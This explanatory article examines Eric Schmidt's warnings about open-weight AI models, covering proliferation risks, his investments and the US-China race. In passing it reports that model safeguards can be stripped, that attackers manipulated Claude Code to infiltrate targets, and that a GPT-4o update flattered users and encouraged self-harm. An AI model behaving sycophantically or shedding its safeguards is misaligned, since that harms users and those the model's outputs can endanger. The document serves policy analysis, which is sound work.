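# Eric Schmidt on open-weight AI models and the spread of dangerous capabilities

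## Open-weight models and Eric Schmidt's part in the debate

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, is prominent in the debate over whether companies should publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. Since 2023 he has warned that releasing such models freely could give terrorists and hostile states help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025, a month after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a strong free model called R1, he also urged Western countries to build more free models of their own or risk losing to China, according to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*. Both positions depend on what a company hands over when it publishes a model and what the company can still do afterwards.

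### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers, and they come to hold what the model learns. Engineers call them weights because they determine how heavily the model counts each part of its input, as the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, explains in *Beyond the binary*. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them can use the model without the developer's help. They need only hardware, and sometimes not much of it. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top of a general index of ability, and the best that fits on one server scores ten points below.

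OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly offer closed models, which means they keep the weights private and run the models on their own computers when customers send requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them, and run the model on their own or rented machines. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that large businesses increasingly like open-weight models because they give businesses control over their data and costs. OpenAI and Google each offer some open models alongside their closed ones, so the labels fit models better than companies.

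Schmidt usually says "open source" for all of this, as do many journalists. In software, the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. For AI, it also requires the complete code used to train and run the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, some of which a developer may have no right to share. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included that description. A few projects are fully open. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

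Schmidt himself has blurred the distinction, saying that open weights mean open training data and that China competes using both. That is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's count. The slip does little to weaken his warning, because a person who wants to run or alter a model needs only the weights. But anyone who wants to know what went into a Chinese model before relying on it cannot find out from the weights alone.

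### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because every user reached the model through OpenAI. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

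The GPT-4o problem came from a bad update, not misuse, but the same kind of control also helps against misuse. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's own machines, where it can monitor them and may discover that a customer is using the model to prepare a cyberattack. It can then close the account, filter out similar requests, retrain the model, or withdraw it altogether. People still find wordings that trick closed models into answering, and a blocked customer may come back under another name, but the company can at least respond after it discovers a problem.

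With a downloaded model, the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. A patch reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker will not. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that taking down the official download page makes a model much harder to find, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. The Centre for Future Generations also says there is "no undo button" for released models.

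Safeguards do not fill the gap. These are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, which Schmidt calls "guardrails". A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so someone running a private copy can leave it out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but users can remove those too. Casper and colleagues conclude that a determined user can undo the safeguards of any open model, so the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious. They note that thousands of open-weight text models have already been altered to remove their safeguards. Users also sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless task.

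Schmidt made the same point in a written statement to the US Senate in 2023, writing that guardrails "appear to be easy to remove by a sophisticated attacker" (Schmidt, in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*). Three years of research have not overturned this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Schmidt's claim about guardrails is therefore well supported, and the dispute is over how much harm follows.

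A developer must therefore do nearly all its safety work before release. In 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019, citing safety concerns, at about the last point when a delay could still help. The Singapore document recommends that developers test before release what a hostile user could turn the model into by retraining it. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing in stages, with limited access first, so that developers can discover unexpected problems while they can still change their plans.

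After a model's weights are released, most of the remaining defences lie outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some of them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. It also finds little concrete evidence yet on how well such measures work against risks from AI.

The permanence of an open-weight release also has benefits. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices, changes the product or goes out of business. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available, without asking the company for special access.

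Schmidt calls the danger proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, where it means the spread of weapons to more states. He uses it for the spread of any dangerous capability to more states and groups. In his Senate statement, he divided the market of 2023 into frontier models, which were the most capable and expensive, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and cheaper "mid-tier" models, which were often open. He wrote that the mid-tier models were eighteen months to two years behind. Much of the world therefore has what one company discovered at great cost within a few years of the discovery, which he called "a large-scale proliferation problem".

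The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only in part. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and can be found by inspectors. Copying a file of weights is nearly free and leaves little to inspect. The spread of open-weight models is therefore harder to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean the models are anywhere near as dangerous.

### Schmidt's roles

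Schmidt is a computer engineer by training, with a doctorate from Berkeley. After a decade as Google's chief executive, he was executive chairman, first of Google and then of its parent company Alphabet, until the end of 2017, and he advised the company until 2020. He warns about open models even though he describes his own background as open source and Google published the code of Android, its operating system for phones, during his time there.

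Schmidt has also had a career in national security. From 2016 to 2020 he led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025 and pressed for $32 billion in government funding for non-military AI research. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. A year later he joined a congressional commission on biotechnology and security, a subject related to his worry about engineered pathogens. He also funds AI safety research through the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

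Most of these posts concerned how the United States stays ahead of its rivals, especially China. That background helps explain why Schmidt fears what hostile groups might do with free American models and also fears a world that runs on free Chinese ones.

### His financial interests

Schmidt has financial stakes in both open and closed models. While he chaired the AI commission, he kept his shares in Alphabet, which were worth more than $5.3 billion in 2019. Alphabet's leading models are closed. His family office, Hillspire, has invested in more than 22 AI companies since 2019.

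Several of Schmidt's investments support open models. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) named him among the first investors in Mistral, a French startup that raised €105 million a month after its founding and soon became known for open-weight models. Berthelot and Patel (2023) reported in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* that he joined the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé that November in announcing a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris. He acknowledged his investments in his 2023 statement to the Senate, which gives Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's 7B as examples of the smaller, often open models and adds "many other companies in which I am an investor".

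He also backs Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, which now presents itself as an American answer to the Chinese open models. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, in a round led by the chipmaker Nvidia. Reuters and Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Reflection on the deal, list Schmidt among the participants. By April 2026 Reflection's chief executive valued the company at $25 billion. It did not release its first model, Beam, until October 2026, and said that in its own tests Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose maker had already replaced it (Forlini). Reflection has agreements to supply the US Departments of Energy and War. Schmidt stands to profit if Western governments and businesses decide they want a non-Chinese open model.

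Schmidt's investments are probably not much reason to discount his warning. He put money into Mistral in the summer of 2023, and within months he was telling senators that cheap, powerful models, many of them open, were a proliferation problem, which was unlikely to help that investment. The warning arguably suited Alphabet, but it is difficult to infer his view from holdings that point in opposite directions. His call for Western open models warrants more discounting because it matches his investments. The order of events counts slightly in his favour, since he made the appeal in February 2025, eight months before the Reflection round closed, but by then he had held his stake in Mistral for more than a year and a half. This does not make his argument wrong, but it needs support beyond his word.

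### The releases that changed the debate

Schmidt's views have moved with the models on offer, and so has the politics around them. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. These are the releases that matter most to the argument:

- July 2023: Llama 2, from Meta. It was among the leading open models when Schmidt wrote to the Senate, and an American one. Many Chinese laboratories first built their own systems on Meta's Llama models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).
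- January 2025: R1, from DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its quality and low cost shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history.
- April 2025: Qwen3, from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Stanford HAI counts the Qwen family among the models that developers around the world use widely, which made it plain that DeepSeek was no isolated case.
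- Mid-2026: GLM-5.2, from Z.ai in Beijing, the model against which Reflection chose to measure Beam. Z.ai brought out its successor, GLM-5.3, in August.
- Summer 2026: Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It went straight to first place in a public contest in which developers judge code for websites without knowing which model wrote it.
- 2026: DeepSeek V4. Around the start of August DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, a version small enough for cheaper hardware. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have made the contest one between open and closed models more than between two countries.

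## Schmidt's warning that free release arms terrorists and hostile states

Schmidt has made his case against the free release of the most capable models in parts, across talks, interviews and essays from 2023 to 2025. He argues that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train but almost nothing to copy, and that training keeps getting cheaper, so more people get strong models every year. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A few of those people will want to do serious harm, and in biology and computing a few people can do a great deal of it. He concludes that governments and companies should limit how far the most capable models spread.

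### From one data centre to everyone

On the podcast Moonshots in July 2025, Schmidt said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out of a single building in Memphis with 200,000 chips, which he priced at about $10 billion. Few organisations can pay that, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use it without paying to train it. In May 2024, he told Gardels in *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance* that open models "immediately go throughout the world", including to China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea. He said that essentially all the work he saw on his latest trip to China had started from Western open models.

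Schmidt also warned at Harvard in October 2023 that cheaper training would let all sorts of nations and groups, some with deadly intent, build AI systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*. Distillation, in which a developer puts thousands of questions to a large model and trains another model on the answers, lowers the cost further. RDCO's *Moonshots EP 207* (2025), a summary of his November appearance on the podcast, puts the cost at about 1% of the original training cost for roughly the same results. Schmidt expects the top ten or so models to have hundreds, then millions, of smaller related models, down to one that runs on a phone and is thousands of times smaller but still very powerful.

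Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. According to Schmidt, American companies complained that DeepSeek had distilled theirs. Dangerous abilities would therefore spread to some extent even if every developer kept its weights private, but publishing the weights removes most of the remaining obstacles. Schmidt told his Harvard audience that talent and algorithms are scarce in AI, and a person who downloads a finished model needs little of either.

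Schmidt told the Senate in November 2023 that open models lagged closed ones by up to two years. The Centre for Future Generations now says they catch up in only a few months. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, governments and companies are warned that a free version will follow, but they now have much less time to prepare for it.

Safeguards do little to slow the spread, partly because companies test a model and add guardrails after training it, as Schmidt explained to the senators. By then the model has learned any dangerous material in its data, and someone who removes the guardrails can regain access to that material.

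Schmidt's argument also depends on there being people who want to do harm. He told Gardels that it is useful to remind the optimists in his industry "that there are evil people". His example was facial recognition, whose inventors did not intend it to be used to control the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, as it now is. That example concerns a powerful government, which might have developed the technology anyway. The argument is stronger for small groups, which could never train a frontier model. The danger requires only one user among millions who wants to start an epidemic, and a company that has published its model's weights cannot deny that person access.

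### Pathogens and cyberattacks

Schmidt gives few checkable details about biological risks. In January 2024 he said at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, that malicious people could use open models to help synthesise deadly pathogens, including viruses. According to Jaworek, who wrote up the talk for NTI, he also warned of large-scale "recipe-based" attacks. Schmidt probably meant that a model could lead a novice through a procedure one step at a time. Four months later he described to Gardels how a user might ask for the first step in making a drug, report back, and ask for the next. He predicted that within five years models would produce 1,000-step recipes for problems in medicine and materials science.

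Schmidt made his most detailed claim on Moonshots in July 2025, when he said an attacker could make a dangerous virus undetectable by changing its structure. He twice declined to say how. Withholding the method was sensible, but he also left out facts he could have given safely, such as how much more help a model gives than a textbook, or whether someone with no laboratory experience could follow the model's instructions.

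He is more concrete about cyberattacks. At the NTI event he described an AI system that looks for weaknesses in a target and keeps attacking until it gets in. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a November 2025 essay for TIME, he imagined an attacker who uses AI models to disrupt a city's power grid for a limited time and then cannot stop what he has started. He overstated the point on Moonshots when he said that AI might produce attacks that humans cannot conceive of, and that there would be no defence because nobody would have thought of them. Some defences work without anyone foreseeing the attack, and Schmidt himself had recommended two in 2024: AI systems that detect attack patterns, and a way to disconnect from the internet entirely.

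Schmidt has come to see the danger as closer. In January 2024, NTI quoted him as "quite convinced" that the next decade would bring "the possibility of extreme risk events". In April 2025 he told an interviewer at the TED conference that the industry thought open models were "not quite at the point of national or global danger", though he could see them getting there, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. That November he wrote in TIME that the expertise needed for a biological attack or an advanced cyberattack "could now be accessible to anyone with a laptop" and an internet connection. He pointed to better reasoning, agents that carry out plans on their own, and the spread of open weights. He cited no serious attack that used an open model, so the change from "not quite" to "now" depends on his own judgement of where these developments lead.

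### Which warnings are about open models

Press coverage often conflates Schmidt's claim that people will misuse AI with his claim that open release makes this worse. In February 2025 he told the BBC that he worried about an "Osama Bin Laden" scenario, in which a truly evil person takes over some part of modern life and uses it to hurt innocent people. He also said that North Korea, Iran or Russia could misuse AI to create biological weapons. The BBC's text, as printed in Saudi Gazette's *Ex-Google boss fears AI could be used by terrorists* (2025), does not mention open models, or the cyberattacks and autonomous weapons that eWeek added to his list.

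Schmidt connected open release to terrorism two months later at TED, when the interviewer asked whether it hands capabilities to adversaries. He called this one of the "wicked hard problems" and said "We don't know" what happens when a really dangerous open model reaches "the Osama bin Ladens of the world".

According to Newsio (2025), someone at the Sifted Summit, a technology conference in London, asked Schmidt on 8 October 2025 whether AI is more destructive than nuclear weapons. He replied that a proliferation problem was "absolutely" possible. MEXC's *Google's Eric Schmidt warns AI could be hacked* (2025) turned this into a claim that AI could be more destructive than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which his quoted words don't support.

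Schmidt then said there was evidence that hackers could strip the guardrails from any model, "closed or open", according to Fox News' *Former Google CEO warns AI systems can be hacked*. If safeguards fail on both kinds of model, what the developer can do afterwards is a better reason to prefer closed models than the strength of their safeguards. Schmidt had made roughly this point at a conference in Shanghai that July, when he said that companies usually manage closed models, which makes them "relatively more controllable", according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025).

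The TIME essay cites a campaign in which attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to infiltrate dozens of targets with very little human help. Anthropic, in which Schmidt is an investor, detected and disrupted the campaign. He cites it in a passage about open-weight models, although Claude is closed. The case shows that a closed model can serve attackers well, but also that its developer can catch them. No developer could have done so if the attackers had been running a downloaded model of the same ability on their own machines.

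The Sifted remark leaves Schmidt with a narrower case against open release than his broadest warnings suggest. The strength of that case depends on how good open models are and on how much misuse the closed-model companies catch, and nobody can count the misuse they miss. While open models are less capable than closed ones, an attacker who needs the best tool has a reason to risk getting caught using a closed model.

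### The remedies he proposes

Schmidt said on Moonshots that he favours open source, and none of these statements calls for a ban on open models. In May 2024 he asked for open models with safeguards that "evil people" cannot back out. He wanted developers to build these in through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. Developers already use this method and users still undo its effects, so his proposal does not explain how to make the safeguards last. According to *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025), he went further in Shanghai and described an ideal AI that "never learns to do bad things". Taken literally, that would mean keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Users could not then unlock it, but they could still try to teach it to the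 model afterwards.

*China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, a 2026 article by Gardels, quotes Schmidt's 2024 remark about safeguards without a date. Because the article also discusses the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the remark reads like a response to the current Chinese models. Noema's *Eric Schmidt* page dates the original interview to 21 May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Schmidt then thought China was about two years behind, an estimate he has since withdrawn. The 2026 article also quotes him as "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source" but omits that he was comparing this with his concern about China's access to advanced chips.

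Schmidt came closer to a rule in his Senate statement, where he proposed capability thresholds. If a model can do some specified dangerous thing, its developers should stop and consider how to handle it. He added that some of the tests would be too dangerous to publish. The Biden administration had instead set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the computing used in training, and by Schmidt's account it proposed to regulate both open and closed models above that threshold. The Trump administration dropped this. Computing is easier to measure than capability, but through distillation a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability while staying far below the threshold. Schmidt's proposal handles that case better. The Centre for Future Generations recommends something similar, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe.

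Schmidt has changed his emphasis on government oversight. In May 2023, Hetzner (2023) reported that he had told governments to leave AI regulation to the big technology companies. In February 2025 he told the BBC "we think it should be regulated", but warned that Europe had regulated too much. He wants private firms to do much of the checking, using AI systems to test other AI systems, because he thinks people alone could not keep up. The weakness, as he admitted to Gardels, is that these rules may not apply to everyone. He expected the leading Western companies to be tightly regulated, but said of the others, "I worry that the rest will not."

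Schmidt also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, though in 2024 he called them a "cost tax" that would slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Chip limits are less effective against someone who downloads a model. A large automated cyberattack may need many chips, but getting instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes takes very little computing.

Schmidt proposes a "no-surprise" rule with China, under which each side would tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier. This could keep one government from panicking over the other's secret project, but it would not stop either country's companies from publishing weights. In Shanghai he listed questions for the two countries to settle, including whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own. The questions that China Daily and Tang report do not include the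 release of weights, although he raised its dangers in the same conversation.

### Uranium, chips and files

Schmidt's fullest plan is a March 2025 paper written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Between great powers, the plan relies mainly on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Against terrorists and other rogue actors, it relies on nonproliferation, which involves tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of powerful models from theft, and building safeguards into the systems.

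The paper treats weights that a developer has released as "irreversibly proliferated", and it draws a red line at open-weight models with a virologist's skills. This is the firmest limit on open release that carries Schmidt's name, but it is much narrower than his general warnings because it would still allow most open models. Enforcing it would require testing models before release and getting Chinese developers to accept the same line, since a single company that ignored it would undo the restraint of all the others.

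Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, and the analogy holds up fairly well because chips are expensive physical objects that governments can try to count. Schmidt pointed out on Moonshots that a chip can even report its own location, because it is a computer. The nuclear analogy also works for weights that a company keeps under guard. Schmidt recalled visiting the place where the United States stores plutonium, a base inside another base, guarded by even more machine guns, and he expects the largest data centres to need similar protection.

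Schmidt also recognises that the nuclear comparison has limits. If the most powerful AI always needs a giant data centre, he said, the world might have ten such systems, and presidents could telephone each other about them. If it can run on a small server, servers running open models will spread everywhere. "We have no control regime for that," he said. He doubted that the abilities would stay in ten places. Later evidence at least partly supports him. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server already comes fairly close to the top. In TIME he noted that the great powers had agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, and that AI has no equivalent arrangement.

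Such an agreement would be harder to write for weights, and the nuclear case suggests guarding physical materials as well. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but a lack of nuclear material stops most groups from building one. Similarly, a model can supply instructions for a biological weapon, but the attacker still has to obtain or build the pathogen and handle it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen their orders. If the analogy is right, governments should guard these materials at least as carefully as weights. The analogy is much less useful for cyberattacks, where the attacker needs only the model, some computers and a target with a flaw.

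## Why Schmidt came to call for Western open models

Until 2025 Schmidt talked about open models mostly as something the West gave away and its rivals picked up. The Chinese work he described in May 2024 had grown out of Western models. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away R1, a model that Americans wanted to use. Schmidt kept warning about terrorists, but he now also feared that much of the world would come to run on Chinese AI because it was free.

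### From DeepSeek to Davos

On 28 January 2025 Schmidt and the AI researcher Dhaval Adjodah published an article in the Washington Post that called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point" in the global race. China had shown that it could compete with the big American companies using fewer resources. According to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), Schmidt wanted more American open-source work and more investment in projects such as Stargate, a huge data-centre venture involving OpenAI. He also urged the leading laboratories to share their training methods. This goes further than publishing weights, since training methods help other developers, including those in China, build the next model.

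Two weeks later, in the Financial Times interview that Slashdot excerpted, he said most of the top American models were closed, with Meta's Llama as the exception. He warned that if nobody acted, China would lead in open source and the rest of the world would be closed-source. He also worried that Western universities could not afford closed models and would stop making discoveries. This last argument is weak, because those universities can download the Chinese model R1 unless they cannot or should not use such models.

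By September he had changed his mind about what China was trying to do. On the All-In podcast he said he had expected a direct race to artificial general intelligence, but found Chinese companies putting AI into consumer apps and robots, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). He feared that other countries would adopt Chinese models because they were open. He made no detailed proposal, but said he would rather see AI proliferate "based on Western values". In November, on Moonshots, he said that most governments lack Western budgets and would settle on Chinese models because those were free, even if they were no better.

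The next month, Schmidt (2025) turned this into advice for Washington in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an article for TIME. He asked government, industry and research institutions to work together to "reclaim open-source leadership". He feared that America would build the most powerful systems and still lose, because other countries would put theirs to better use. His evidence was a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. The poll supports his point about use inside China, but it is not evidence of whether Brazil or Kenya will choose a Chinese model.

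At Davos in January 2026, Schmidt said Europe must fund its own open-source laboratories and deal with its energy prices, or it would end up using Chinese models, which was "probably not a good outcome for Europe", according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Europe Must Invest in Open Source AI or Cede To China* (2026). Mistral, in which he had invested, is an obvious candidate for such funding.

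His tone was milder at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026. He predicted that most countries would use Chinese models, and credited China with lower costs and faster deployment. But he also said that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. The source is China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), a report of a few sentences in a state newspaper that had good reason to choose his friendlier remarks. It mentions no call for Western open models, but that is only weak evidence that he made none.

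### The clip that went viral in June 2026

Between Davos and San Francisco, Schmidt gave a talk about open models that drew wide attention in China, where a clip of it trended on social media on 25 June 2026. In the clip, he says that he likes having a real competitor but dislikes China's drive to spread open-source AI. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) confirmed that the clip was genuine and placed it in May 2026, at the second AI+ Expo, a Washington event run by Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project.

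ITHome gave the right year for the talk but the wrong number for the Expo. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported from the Expo in June 2025 that it was in its second year. The talk took place in 2026. In *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), a transcript of the whole session from a video dated 13 May 2026, Schmidt says that China released DeepSeek V4 the week before, and V4 did not exist in 2025.

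ITHome's headline has Schmidt complaining that Chinese open source is "not under our control", and the article adds that he meant the technology was largely outside anyone's control. The complaint in the headline could be about lost American influence or about nobody being able to stop misuse, and the full talk shows that he meant at least the second. Later in the talk, he imagined a malicious person adding more powerful abilities to DeepSeek, and warned of a new type of terrorist. With the major American models, he said, a company is in charge and the authorities know whom to contact. The transcript gives American building costs in yen and has probably been machine-translated, so it is more reliable for his argument than for his exact words.

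### From years to six months

Schmidt's estimate of China's lag has shrunk quickly. In 2024 he put the United States two or three years ahead, according to TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt says DeepSeek marks a ‘turning point’* (2025), and in his interview with Gardels that May he said about two. In the spring of 2026 he said he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, but that current analysis put it within six months. He again said about six months in October. He also mentioned a six-month gap in his June 2025 Expo speech, but he was describing an imaginary rival in a story about countries bombing each other's data centres.

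Schmidt attributed the change partly to chips. He had worked with both the Trump and Biden administrations to limit China's access to advanced hardware, and he thought the policy had worked until recently. Chinese engineers were now writing cleverer software to get close to the performance of the top American models on slower chips, including Huawei's Ascend.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the consensus in Silicon Valley is also that the leading open Chinese models are six months behind. Some of the people who build those models are gloomier. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind because it had only 5% of America's computing power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap might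 not have narrowed. These views are partly compatible, since a company can nearly match its rival's latest product while having far less capacity to build the next one. Schmidt has not said what his six-month figure measures.

A short lag leaves less time to prepare for free models with dangerous abilities. It also strengthens his second fear, because a government that chooses the free Chinese model gives up very little quality.

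### Would the world adopt Chinese models, and would influence follow?

Schmidt argues that the best American models are closed and cost money, while the best Chinese ones are free and nearly as good. He concludes that poorer governments, universities and perhaps Europe will adopt the Chinese models, and that China will gain influence over the people who use them.

The first two steps are mostly right. R1's success pushed Chinese companies towards openness. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, a director there, said its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous a company could become by releasing a model. Li added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so it had to offer the weights to enter the market. Baidu also moved from closed models to publishing some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI. However, ByteDance keeps its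 Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service. Alibaba released weights again with Qwen 3.8, though it wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model.

Schmidt also tends to leave out that "free" applies only to downloading the weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster points out. A poor country's ministry would more likely run a small model or rent a large one from a hosting company. It would still probably pay less than for a closed American model, so Schmidt's conclusion holds, but price alone explains less than he suggests.

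Adoption figures support the direction of his forecast. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, and Cheung and Wang also describe quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Developers have made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than of any other model family there. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, so an inability to afford alternatives is unlikely to explain its choice.

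None of this shows that most countries use Chinese models, or soon will. Download counts leave out closed models, because nobody downloads those, so they cannot show whether a Kenyan civil servant uses Qwen or ChatGPT. One person can also download a model many times, or download it and never run it. Schmidt's prediction looks good for the models that developers build on, but it is still a guess about the models that governments and the public use.

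Some Chinese scholars expect China's open models to spread its influence, as Schmidt fears. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries adopting these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which Zhang calls using technology to carry rules. In July 2026, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that no major Western democracy was among them. The influence may also reach individual users. Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) argues that the Communist Party's information control is built into Chinese models and can spread with them, along with narratives Beijing favours.

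Dependence is a weaker part of the case, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. The Chinese government values open weights partly for that reason, since it and its military can run them offline on secret data. A European ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines gets the same protection. It would still depend on Alibaba for new versions, though, and might not notice a political slant in the model.

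The worry also extends to industry. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models reduce the computing needed to put AI to work, so Chinese factories can use them widely and collect valuable data. American chip limits do little to prevent this. The argument fits Schmidt's fear in TIME that America could win at the frontier and lose elsewhere. But a Western open model would not obviously help, since Chinese factories could use it too.

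### Does China open its training data?

On All-In, Schmidt said that China was competing with "open weights and open training data". He was broadly right about the weights, and HeraldNet's *How China’s DeepSeek opened up AI better than OpenAI* describes DeepSeek as an open-weight system. But what he said about training data is wrong as a general claim, as Mozilla's count of open releases indicates. Access to the data may even get harder, since *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering controls on both training data and weights in July 2026.

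The error matters mainly for his fear of Chinese influence, because a political slant is easier to trace in a model's training data than in its weights.

### What Beijing did about its best models

Schmidt's forecast assumes that China will keep giving its best models away, which was in doubt in the summer of 2026. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some not yet released. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the talks covered open as well as closed models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) observed that such limits would probably raise costs for many businesses, which shows how extensive the dependence Schmidt describes already was.

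Beijing did not impose those limits in August. On August 13, Cheung and Wang wrote that legal scholars and state media were increasingly discussing tiered controls, but that none of this had reached legislation. Under one proposal, developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive models would in principle stay closed. Four days later, Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, both of which Xi Jinping had called for in a July speech. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

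On 16 October, China formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology. It excludes access through apps, websites and other online services, as well as technology that developers have already made public, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once, and public comment on the draft was open until 15 November. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft therefore gives Beijing a way to hold back a particular model while letting exports in general continue.

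One reason the ministry gave was misuse, including AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has gone further and proposed banning the release of any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. That is close to the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*. One academic's proposal is far from a treaty, but it suggests Schmidt's hope of getting China to accept such a line is not absurd.

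### Two warnings in one week

In the same week of February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, Schmidt told the Financial Times that the West needed more open models and told the BBC that he feared terrorists would misuse AI. The BBC headlined its article *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. He did not single out open models in that warning, but he did in his TED remarks two months later, which are in tension with his call for more of them.

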